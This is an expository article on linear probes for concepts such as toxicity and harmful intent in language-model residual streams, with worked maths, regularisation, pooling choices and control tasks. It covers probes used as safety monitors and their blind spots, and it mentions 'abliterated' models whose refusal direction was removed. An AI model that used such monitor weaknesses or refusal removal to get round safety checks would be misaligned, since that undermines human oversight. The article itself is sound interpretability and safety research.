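# Linear probes for locating concepts such as toxicity in transformer residual streams, and how reliable they are across layers

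## The residual stream, concept directions and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as whether a text is toxic, from a neural network's internal activations. Researchers fit the probe after the network has been trained and leave the network unchanged. The probe's weight vector has the same number of dimensions as the activation, so it defines a direction in activation space, and many studies interpret that direction as the model's representation of the concept. How far that interpretation holds, and whether a direction found at one layer works at another, depend on how a language model builds up its activations.

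### A running sum of layer outputs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a table and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model used in much of the toxicity work, has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two newer models, use vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each vector separately.

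Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It adds its output, so that at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. With x as one token's vector on entering a layer, the update is

x′ = x + Attention(norm(x))

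new x = x′ + MLP(norm(x′))

where the attention block also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, and norm is a rescaling.

A layer's output stays in the residual stream until a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation in some MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, as one would expect of a neuron that erases what it detects. They also point out that the stream has no privileged basis because, normalisation aside, rotating the whole space and every weight matrix to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason for any single coordinate to represent a concept, and it makes more sense to look for concepts along directions, each of which mixes many coordinates.

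GPT-2 and most of its successors apply the norm step before each block. GPT-2's version, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. The block receives this rescaled copy, while the stream itself keeps its length. The block's output therefore depends on the stream's direction and hardly at all on its length, so adding the same vector to the stream has less effect where the stream is already long.

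### Value vectors and the vocabulary readout

An MLP block's output breaks down into simple parts. With y for the normalised input and n for the number of neurons,

MLP(y) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · y)

Neuron i has two vectors of weights, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. Its activation mᵢ is the dot product of the input with kᵢ, passed through a non-linear function f. The neuron adds vᵢ, scaled by mᵢ, to the residual stream. Both vectors stay fixed after training, so a new text changes only the activations. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, which gives 98,304 value vectors. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models use a gated variant of the MLP. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) shows that the output of this variant is also a sum of value vectors scaled by their activations, with a more complicated rule for mᵢ.

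After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the output embedding matrix E, which has one row per vocabulary token. Exponentiating the resulting scores and scaling them to sum to one gives the next-token probabilities. Researchers can also multiply E by other internal vectors. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) did this with value vectors in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. If we ignore the final normalisation, adding a value vector v, scaled by m, to the stream multiplies a token's unnormalised probability by exp(m e·v), where e is the token's row in E. The product Ev therefore ranks the vocabulary by how strongly v promotes each token. This is called the vocabulary readout, or logit lens.

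To test whether such rankings are meaningful, Geva and colleagues sampled ten value vectors per layer from a 12-layer GPT-2 and had graduate students look for patterns in each vector's top 30 tokens. The students assigned 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. The rankings therefore carry real information, but because people also find themes in noise, a suggestive word list is weak evidence on its own.

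An unintelligible word list is even weaker evidence, because a vector from a middle layer can matter a great deal to the computation and still read out as gibberish. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2. On average, the token a model finally predicted reached the top rank in the readout at layer 9.2 and stayed there. At every depth, the attention blocks' outputs were 75 to 96 degrees away from the final prediction.

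### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers noticed long ago that directions in word embeddings might represent concepts, since "king" minus "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman". The general claim is now called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity to a 2022 statement that neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space, and they show that the strength of the case for it depends heavily on how it is worded. The strong version, that all features are linear, has counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version, that some features are linear, has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample could be one of the features that aren't linear.

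Their remedy is to state the hypothesis for one model, one place in the model, one feature and one dataset at a time. They cite the example of a small model trained on the board game Othello, which Neel Nanda and others studied. Linear probes for telling black stones from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy reached 99% when the labels were changed to "mine" and "yours". The information was already linear, but under labels the researchers had not tried at first.

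By contrast, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the empirical support as overwhelming, but adds a complication called superposition. Models represent many features in overlapping subspaces, so a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can also pick up features that happened to occur alongside the concept. For toxicity, the most likely such feature is swearing.

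### What a probe computes

Given an activation h, a linear probe computes the score

z = w · h + b

and predicts the concept when z is above zero. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applies this rule token by token to flag harmful or dishonest text. The points where z equals zero form a flat boundary perpendicular to w, and z grows in proportion to the distance from it. Any part of h at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. To judge a whole text, researchers often average over its tokens, and since the score is linear it makes no difference whether they average the activations first or the scores afterwards. Several methods exist for choosing w and b from labelled examples, and they can give quite different directions.

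Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the technique for image classifiers. They gave each layer its own linear classifier, which predicted the image's class from that layer's features alone and did not affect the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest point they probed. A later layer cannot hold more information about the image than the earlier layers it is computed from, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use.

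*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research behind the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes are more elaborate than a single linear probe, but they need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

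Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe when the concept is rare. If one comment in a hundred is toxic, a probe that labels every comment non-toxic is 99% accurate. Many studies instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so b has no effect on it, and a probe can keep a high AUROC on new data even when zero has become a useless threshold for that data.

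### When two directions count as similar

The standard measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths: cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

A cosine that would be unremarkable in three dimensions can be far from chance in thousands. If we rotate a d-dimensional space so that a fixed direction u lies along the first axis, the cosine between u and a random unit vector v is v's first coordinate. The squares of v's d coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. That is 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions, and about 0.031 in GPT-2 medium's 1,024. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, which is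 nearly perpendicular, but in 4,096 dimensions it is more than six standard deviations from the chance average of zero.

A cosine near zero is therefore unremarkable. Lee and colleagues describe in their survey how a claim that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions became less convincing after others noticed that random concepts are nearly perpendicular too. High cosines also need care, because the best match to a given direction among 98,304 random vectors in 1,024 dimensions should have a cosine of about 0.14 by chance.

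The 1/√d figure also assumes that directions spread evenly through the space, but activations do not. Oskin measured how many equally active dimensions would account for the variation in the stream, and the number fell to roughly ten in the middle of those 768-dimensional models. Two random directions confined to ten dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.32. The figure of 0.016 is therefore a lower bound on the typical cosine expected by chance, and a fair test compares a cosine with those of control directions obtained from the same activations in the same way.

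### What "toxicity" means in these studies

In practice, a text counts as toxic if a human rater labels it toxic or a particular classifier gives it a high score. Toxicity probes are usually trained on the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification data, which contains 561,808 online comments, each marked toxic or non-toxic. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used it to study GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, and Yang and colleagues used it again on four models.

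To test whether a model produces toxic text, researchers need prompts that provoke it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each of four toxicity bands, and split each into a prompt and a continuation of equal length. For 1,225 of the prompts, each of five unmodified language models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Some of these prompts are toxic themselves, while others are innocent fragments that end with words like "full of". Later work mostly uses a challenge set of 1,199 prompts, and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) still uses it.

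The scores came from Perspective API, an online classifier run by Jigsaw, which counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. Its AUROC on comments was 0.97. Three of the authors judged samples by hand and agreed with it on 88% of web documents but only 80% of texts written by GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues also warn that such classifiers overrate toxicity in African American English and in sentences that merely mention a minority identity, partly because they rely on swearwords and slurs. A probe trained on similar labels may well have the same biases.

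Perspective's scores have also changed over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts data in February 2023, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Jigsaw had retrained the classifier in the meantime. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable unless someone rescores the old texts, which will be impossible after the service ends on December 31, 2026, the date given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

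Yang and colleagues instead used Detoxify, a BERT-based classifier that estimates how likely each text is to be toxic. They report an average score of 0.545 for unmodified GPT-2 medium on 1,199 challenge prompts, compared with the 0.453 that Lee and colleagues obtained using Perspective. Differences in how the two teams generated text may account for some of the gap, but a toxicity score is hard to interpret without knowing which classifier produced it.

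Both teams also fine-tuned their models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of continuations of the same prompt, here a harmless one to prefer and a toxic one to reject. DPO adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred continuation more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the original model.

### Detecting, removing and steering

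Once researchers have a concept's direction, scaled to a unit vector u, they can use it to detect the concept, remove it or steer the model. Detection computes u · h without changing the activation h. Projection removal replaces h with h − (u · h)u, which deletes the component along u, whatever its size. Steering replaces h with h + αu, which adds the same vector to every activation, moving it towards the concept if α is positive and away from it if α is negative.

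A direction that works for one of these uses can fail at another. Detection works as long as toxic and harmless texts differ along u for any reason, so a direction that only tracks swearing will do well on comments full of swearing. Removal works only if the concept cannot be recovered from the rest of the activation. Steering works only if later layers respond to a shift along u by changing toxicity and not something else. A probe's accuracy is direct evidence only about detection. As Lee and colleagues stress in their survey, a classifier's ability to decode a feature from an activation does not establish that the model uses that feature to produce its output.

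## How a probe direction is fitted from labelled text

To fit a probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, runs them through the model, stores the activations at one layer, reduces each text's activations to a single vector and computes a direction that separates the two classes. A different choice at any of these steps can produce a very different direction from the same model.

### Choosing the texts and the layer

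The two sets of texts should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests using harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of 520 direct instructions to do something harmful, and harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting the probes. Swearing causes a similar problem in toxic comments, but the remedy is less obvious because deleting the swearwords also deletes much of the toxicity.

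Researchers usually read the residual stream at a layer's output. Some choose the layer in advance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), for example, uses layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Others fit a probe at every layer and keep the layer whose probe performs best on separate validation texts, as Llorente-Saguer did.

### Reducing many tokens to one score

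A text of T tokens has T activations at the chosen layer, h₁ to h_T, but it needs a single score. The common ways of pooling the tokens are

last token: z = w · h_T

mean: z = w · (h₁ + … + h_T) / T

maximum: z = the largest of w · h₁, …, w · h_T

leaving out the constant b. In these models attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's activation is the only one that can reflect the whole text. An average counts every token equally, which dilutes a signal present in only a few of them, such as one slur in a long comment. A maximum keeps that signal but is more sensitive to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which describes these trade-offs, found no overall winner: the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum for social and governance content.

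"Maximum" can also mean two things. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses the formula above, in which the probe scores every token and the text receives the highest score. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) and Llorente-Saguer instead take the maximum of each coordinate across tokens and then score the resulting vector. That vector can combine coordinates from many tokens, so it may not resemble any activation the model produced, and its score can differ from the highest token score.

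Another option is to learn the pooling. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention probes, in which a second trained vector q gives each token a weight proportional to exp(q · h) and the probe classifies the weighted average of the activations. The score depends on both q and w, so w alone does not describe the detector.

Evidence on the best pooling method is mixed. For probes of a model's uncertainty, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that the last token of the response did about as well as the average on familiar data. On unfamiliar data the average was more robust, and the last token was no more robust than one picked at random. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on three models, averaging lowered AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and raised it by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, though the sentiment gains were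 not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Taking the maximum lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10. But they had fitted that direction on last tokens only and then applied it to every token, so the drop reflects this mismatch and does not show that a probe fitted for maximum pooling would do badly.

### Three ways to compute the direction

From here on, hᵢ is the pooled activation of text i. Let μ₁ be the average activation of the texts with the concept and μ₀ the average of those without it. The simplest direction is the mean difference,

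Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

which takes no account of how much activations vary within each class. The Fisher discriminant corrects for that variation:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Linear discriminant analysis uses the direction w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the two class means and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each coordinate around its class average, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. This direction maximizes (w · Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw), the squared gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the variance of the scores within a class. If both classes have normal distributions with the same Σ, no other score has a higher AUROC.

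Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, does not compute averages or covariances directly. It models the probability that text i has the concept as

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · hᵢ + b)))

and chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, minus a penalty of (c/2)|w|² that discourages large weights. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (1/c) × the sum over all texts of (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ

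where yᵢ is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest. Each text therefore contributes in proportion to how wrong its prediction is. With a very strong penalty, w is so small that every text gets nearly the same prediction, and the sum points along the mean difference. At the other extreme, when the penalty is close to zero and a flat boundary can separate the training texts perfectly, w approaches the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest texts. With unlimited data from two normal distributions that share a covariance, logistic regression gives the Fisher discriminant. "A logistic regression probe" can therefore mean quite different directions, depending on the penalty and the amount of data.

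### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The concept raises the first by 1 on average and has no effect on the second, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates are normally distributed with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

The best detector is proportional to (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees away from the mean difference. For normal distributions with a shared covariance,

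AUROC = Φ(w · Δμ / √(2wᵀΣw))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Along (1, 0), the gap between the class averages is 1 and the variance is 1, so the AUROC is Φ(0.71), or 0.76. Along (1, −0.8) the gap is still 1, because the classes have the same average on the second coordinate. But the variance drops to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, and the AUROC rises to Φ(1.18), or 0.88.

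On its own, the second coordinate detects the concept no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. It helps the probe because its noise is correlated with the noise in the first coordinate. The best linear estimate of the first coordinate's noise is 0.8 times the second's, and subtracting that estimate leaves a cleaner signal. Someone who read the weights as showing how the concept changes each coordinate would wrongly conclude that it lowers the second.

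### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem before language-model researchers, when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish filters from patterns in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second sensor from the first, so it gives them weights of equal size even though the brain signal appears only in the first. They warn that a surgeon guided by such weights could remove the wrong tissue.

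They also give a formula for converting a filter into its pattern. For a single probe,

pattern ∝ Cw

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations over both classes together. Each entry of Cw is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the two-dimensional example, with equally many texts in each class, C(1, −0.8) = (0.61, 0), so the conversion recovers the direction of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker show that this holds in general: the pattern belonging to the Fisher discriminant is exactly proportional to the mean difference. That gives one reason to doubt that the best detector is also the best direction for steering, a comparison they go on to make.

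Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 samples, 64 channels and different background noise. A distractor was six times as prominent as the signal. The weights from logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern without a penalty, and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. The converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99, as did the covariance of each channel with the label, which for two classes is a rescaled mean difference. The weights also varied much more between datasets than the patterns did.

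Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern cannot separate two processes that occur together, so converting a probe's weights into a pattern would not remove swearing from a toxicity direction.

### Many dimensions and few examples

We knew Σ exactly in the two-dimensional example, but for a real model researchers have to estimate it from the training texts. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The vectors from 200 texts, 100 in each class, can vary around their class averages along at most 198 independent directions. The measured within-class variance is zero along the remaining 3,898, so the estimated Σ has no inverse and researchers can't compute the Fisher discriminant from it.

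Worse, a direction with zero measured noise looks like a perfect detector. If the class averages differ at all along it, every toxic training text gets one score and every harmless text gets another. But the zero only reflects the shortage of texts, and new texts will vary along that direction too. The standard remedy is to regularise, which here means adding a constant λ to every diagonal entry of Σ:

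w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. This amounts to assuming that every direction has at least λ of noise. Along each principal axis of the measured noise, with variance e, the formula divides the mean difference's component by e + λ. It therefore corrects strongly for the noisiest axes and hardly distinguishes among those where e is much smaller than λ. As λ grows, w_λ approaches the mean difference. As λ shrinks to zero, it approaches the Fisher discriminant if Σ has an inverse. If Σ has none, it approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside every direction in which the training texts varied, which is the seemingly perfect detector just described.

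In the two-dimensional example, the family runs as follows.

| λ | Direction | Angle from the mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (1, −0.80) | 39° | 0.88 |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 22° | 0.84 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 4° | 0.77 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 |

Any λ above zero makes the detector worse here, because Σ contains no estimation error. When Σ is estimated from a few thousand texts in several thousand dimensions, the best λ is above zero but not very large. Sadeghi and Becker tried values from a thousandth of τ to a thousand times τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate. They used 2,944 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and 1,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. In all three models, detection was best with λ between about one and three times τ, where AUROC on held-out texts was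 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. Its lowest scores were on Gemma-3-12B, where it was little better than guessing for either concept.

The right λ differs between models. In the layers studied, τ was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so setting λ to 1 would give something close to the mean difference in Llama and almost no regularisation in Gemma. The effect of the penalty in logistic regression also depends on the scale of the activations, so a library's default setting can regularise heavily for one model and hardly at all for another. Haufe and colleagues consider regularisation indispensable when data are scarce, but warn that it does not turn a filter into a pattern. Even a filter with only a few nonzero weights may be extracting a signal spread over many channels.

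Researchers choose λ, and often the layer, by comparing results, so they need one set of texts for fitting the probe, another for making these choices and a third for reporting results. The sets must also be independent. TruthfulQA has about seven answers per question, so Sadeghi and Becker kept all the answers to a question in the same set. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by detecting the question.

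### Harmful intent in twelve models

Llorente-Saguer applied the whole procedure to 12 small models, each with roughly a billion parameters or fewer. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), with three versions from each family: a base model trained only to predict text, an instruction-tuned model trained to answer requests, and an "abliterated" model. Abliteration is a community modification that removes from the weights a direction responsible for refusing harmful requests.

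The fitting set had 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and another 50 of each were used to choose the layer. The evaluation set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, many from sources not used in fitting. The harmless prompts included 250 from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions that look dangerous. The main analysis took the maximum of each coordinate over the prompt's tokens.

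Soft-AUC produced the best-performing direction. It starts from the mean difference and adjusts the direction w to increase the average of 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (hᵢ − hⱼ))) over all pairs of a harmful prompt i and a harmless prompt j. This average is a smooth substitute for AUROC. Soft-AUC's AUROC averaged 0.982 over the 12 models and never fell below 0.970, while the mean difference averaged 0.975. The two directions differed by only 9 degrees on average, perhaps partly because Soft-AUC starts from the mean difference. Fifty examples per class were enough for the mean difference, but Soft-AUC was still improving at 100.

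The mean difference did much worse in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The reason is uncertain because the two studies differ in models, concepts and pooling. But harmful instructions also differ from everyday ones in topic, which probably makes their averages easier to tell apart than those of true and false answers to the same question.

AUROC also understates the practical difference between the two methods. When Llorente-Saguer set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts raised a false alarm, Soft-AUC caught 80% of harmful prompts and the mean difference caught 71%, although their AUROCs differed by only 0.007. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas detection at a low false-alarm rate depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.939 on the same prompts but caught only 30% of the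 harmful ones at the same false-alarm rate. Two other safety classifiers beat the probes on both measures. Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of harmful prompts and WildGuard caught more than 99%.

Low false-alarm rates matter because harmful requests are usually rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a probe that catches 80% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate still raises about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Such low rates are also hard to measure, since 1% of 750 harmless prompts is only seven or eight prompts. For one of the 12 models, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 0.46 to 0.84. Measured against Alpaca prompts alone, Soft-AUC caught 87% of new AdvBench prompts but only 60% of prompts from HarmBench and 65% from JailbreakBench, which were not used to fit it.

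Deleting the refusal direction barely changed detection. In the per-model results, each abliterated model's AUROC was within 0.007 of its instruction-tuned counterpart's (the difference is 0.003 in the paper's abstract). A probe could therefore still detect harmfulness in models that no longer had the usual mechanism for refusing.

Llorente-Saguer also took the mean difference from each base model and applied it unchanged to the instruction-tuned version.

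| Family | Angle between the two models' own directions | AUROC, borrowed / own direction | Detection at 1% false alarms, borrowed / own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 / 0.975 | 60% / 64% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 / 0.987 | 82% / 82% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 / 0.988 | 75% / 83% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 / 0.979 | 18% / 75% |

In three families, the borrowed direction did nearly as well as one fitted to the model itself. In Gemma-3, its AUROC was still fairly high, but it missed more than four-fifths of harmful prompts at the 1% threshold. A new direction fitted to the instruction-tuned Gemma worked well, so the model still encoded the information, but along a different direction. Llorente-Saguer does not know why Gemma differs. Moving directions from instruction-tuned to abliterated models lowered AUROC by at most 0.003 in any family, including Gemma.

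Changing the pooling changed the direction as much as instruction tuning did in Gemma. For the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer wrapped each prompt in the model's chat format and fitted two directions at the same layer, one from coordinate maxima and one from the last token, where the model is about to begin its reply. The two directions were 63 to 78 degrees apart, with an average of 73. That average corresponds to a cosine of 0.29, about ten times what would be expected by chance in spaces of this size, so the directions are loosely related. The maxima direction was fitted with Soft-AUC and the last-token direction with the mean difference, but these methods were close in the main analysis, so pooling probably accounts for most of the angle.

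Both directions detected harmful prompts almost perfectly, with average AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.991. Each also worked on activations pooled the other way, with AUROCs of 0.983 for the maxima direction and 0.940 for the last-token direction. Llorente-Saguer then deleted the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new probes. Those fitted on the last token reached AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.81, while the AUROCs of those fitted on maxima changed by no more than 0.02. The best layer also depended on the pooling. In Qwen2.5, it was layer 20 for maxima and layer 12 for the last token.

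Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two directions capture one feature or separate features. Either way, a probe direction depends on the fitting procedure as well as the model. We can therefore learn about the models from a difference between two layers' or two models' directions only if both directions were fitted with the same texts, pooling, method and regularisation.

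## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

If a probe separates toxic comments from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.95, that shows only that the activations contain linearly readable information that predicts the label. The probe may be detecting swearwords, or topics that people get abusive about, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model represents toxicity itself. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes, since later layers may not respond to the probe's direction.

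A probe can predict a property that the model doesn't use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey of the method, attributes this to the way researchers build probes. They train a model for one task, freeze it and then fit the probe for another, so nothing ties the probe's accuracy to the model's own predictions. In an experiment by Belinkov and two colleagues, all the model's training examples had the same value of a linguistic property. The property therefore couldn't help the model with its task, yet a probe could still learn to predict it from the activations. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

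### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also have memorised its training labels instead of reading a property from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a test for this and applies it to probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. Most words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can do well by identifying the word and memorising its usual tag, without using any grammatical information the model has computed.

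Hewitt and Liang measured how accurate a probe could be through memorisation alone. They assigned a random tag to every word in the vocabulary and relabelled the corpus with these tags, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. The probes below were trained on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using about 40,000 sentences.

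| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Linear probes learned the random tags less well, but still memorised many of them.

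Selectivity also reversed a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang also replaced ELMo's trained layers with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The probe's accuracy there was 96.3%, so by accuracy alone the second layer seemed to have gained almost nothing from training, but selectivity was only 20.6. They attribute these results to word identity being easier to read from the untrained network and the first layer, while a probe on the second layer has to rely more on what the model has computed from context. A difference of 0.6 points in accuracy between layers may therefore have little to do with the concept being probed.

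*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags can only come from the probe. If a model's activations make word identity easy to read, they also make random tags easy to learn. One probe in the study scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other experiments suggested the opposite.

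A more serious problem is that toxicity labels apply to whole comments, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to sentences. Control tasks rely on words recurring in the test set with the same random tag, but comments hardly ever recur. If we gave every comment a random label, no probe could predict the labels of new comments, so good and bad probes would both score about 0.5 on the control task.

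Researchers still use control tasks when some feature of the inputs recurs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original recipe to part-of-speech tags, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as a check on a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The study therefore fitted control probes to the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the control probes by an average of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B.

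A toxicity probe that only detects swearing would easily beat a control trained on shuffled labels, because swearing predicts the toxic label and shuffling destroys that relationship. A different baseline is needed to show that the probe only detects swearing.

### Shortcuts in toxicity and harm data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset without being the concept. Suppose a share p of toxic comments and a share q of harmless ones contain a swearword, and a detector gives a score of 1 to comments with a swearword and 0 to the rest. Counting ties as half,

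AUROC = (1 + p − q) / 2

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.05, the detector's accuracy is 0.875. On a forum where friends swear at each other in a friendly way and much of the abuse contains no swear words, p might be 0.3 and q 0.25, and the same detector's accuracy would drop to 0.525.

A probe can also rely on identity terms. If most training comments that mention a minority are attacks on it, a probe can lower its training error by giving weight to the group's name, and will then flag harmless sentences about the group. When toxic and harmless texts come from different collections, a probe can use differences in formatting, such as the full stops that Llorente-Saguer had to strip from AdvBench. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that a probe can rely on correlated features even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

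These shortcuts are available before the model has computed anything. Consider a mean-pooled probe on the token embeddings. If token v occurs n_v times in a text of T tokens and has embedding e_v, then, leaving out b and any position vectors, the score is

z = the sum over the vocabulary of (n_v / T)(w · e_v)

A linear probe on averaged token embeddings is a word-count classifier in which each token v has the weight w · e_v, where w is the probe's weight vector and e_v is the token's embedding. The residual stream keeps the embeddings until some layer cancels them, so a probe on a later layer may still depend partly on word counts. An ordinary word-count classifier trained on the same texts can help detect this. So can the same probe fitted to an untrained copy of the model, whose activations reflect which tokens are present but nothing learned about their meaning. If either baseline does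 as well as the real probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has learned the concept.

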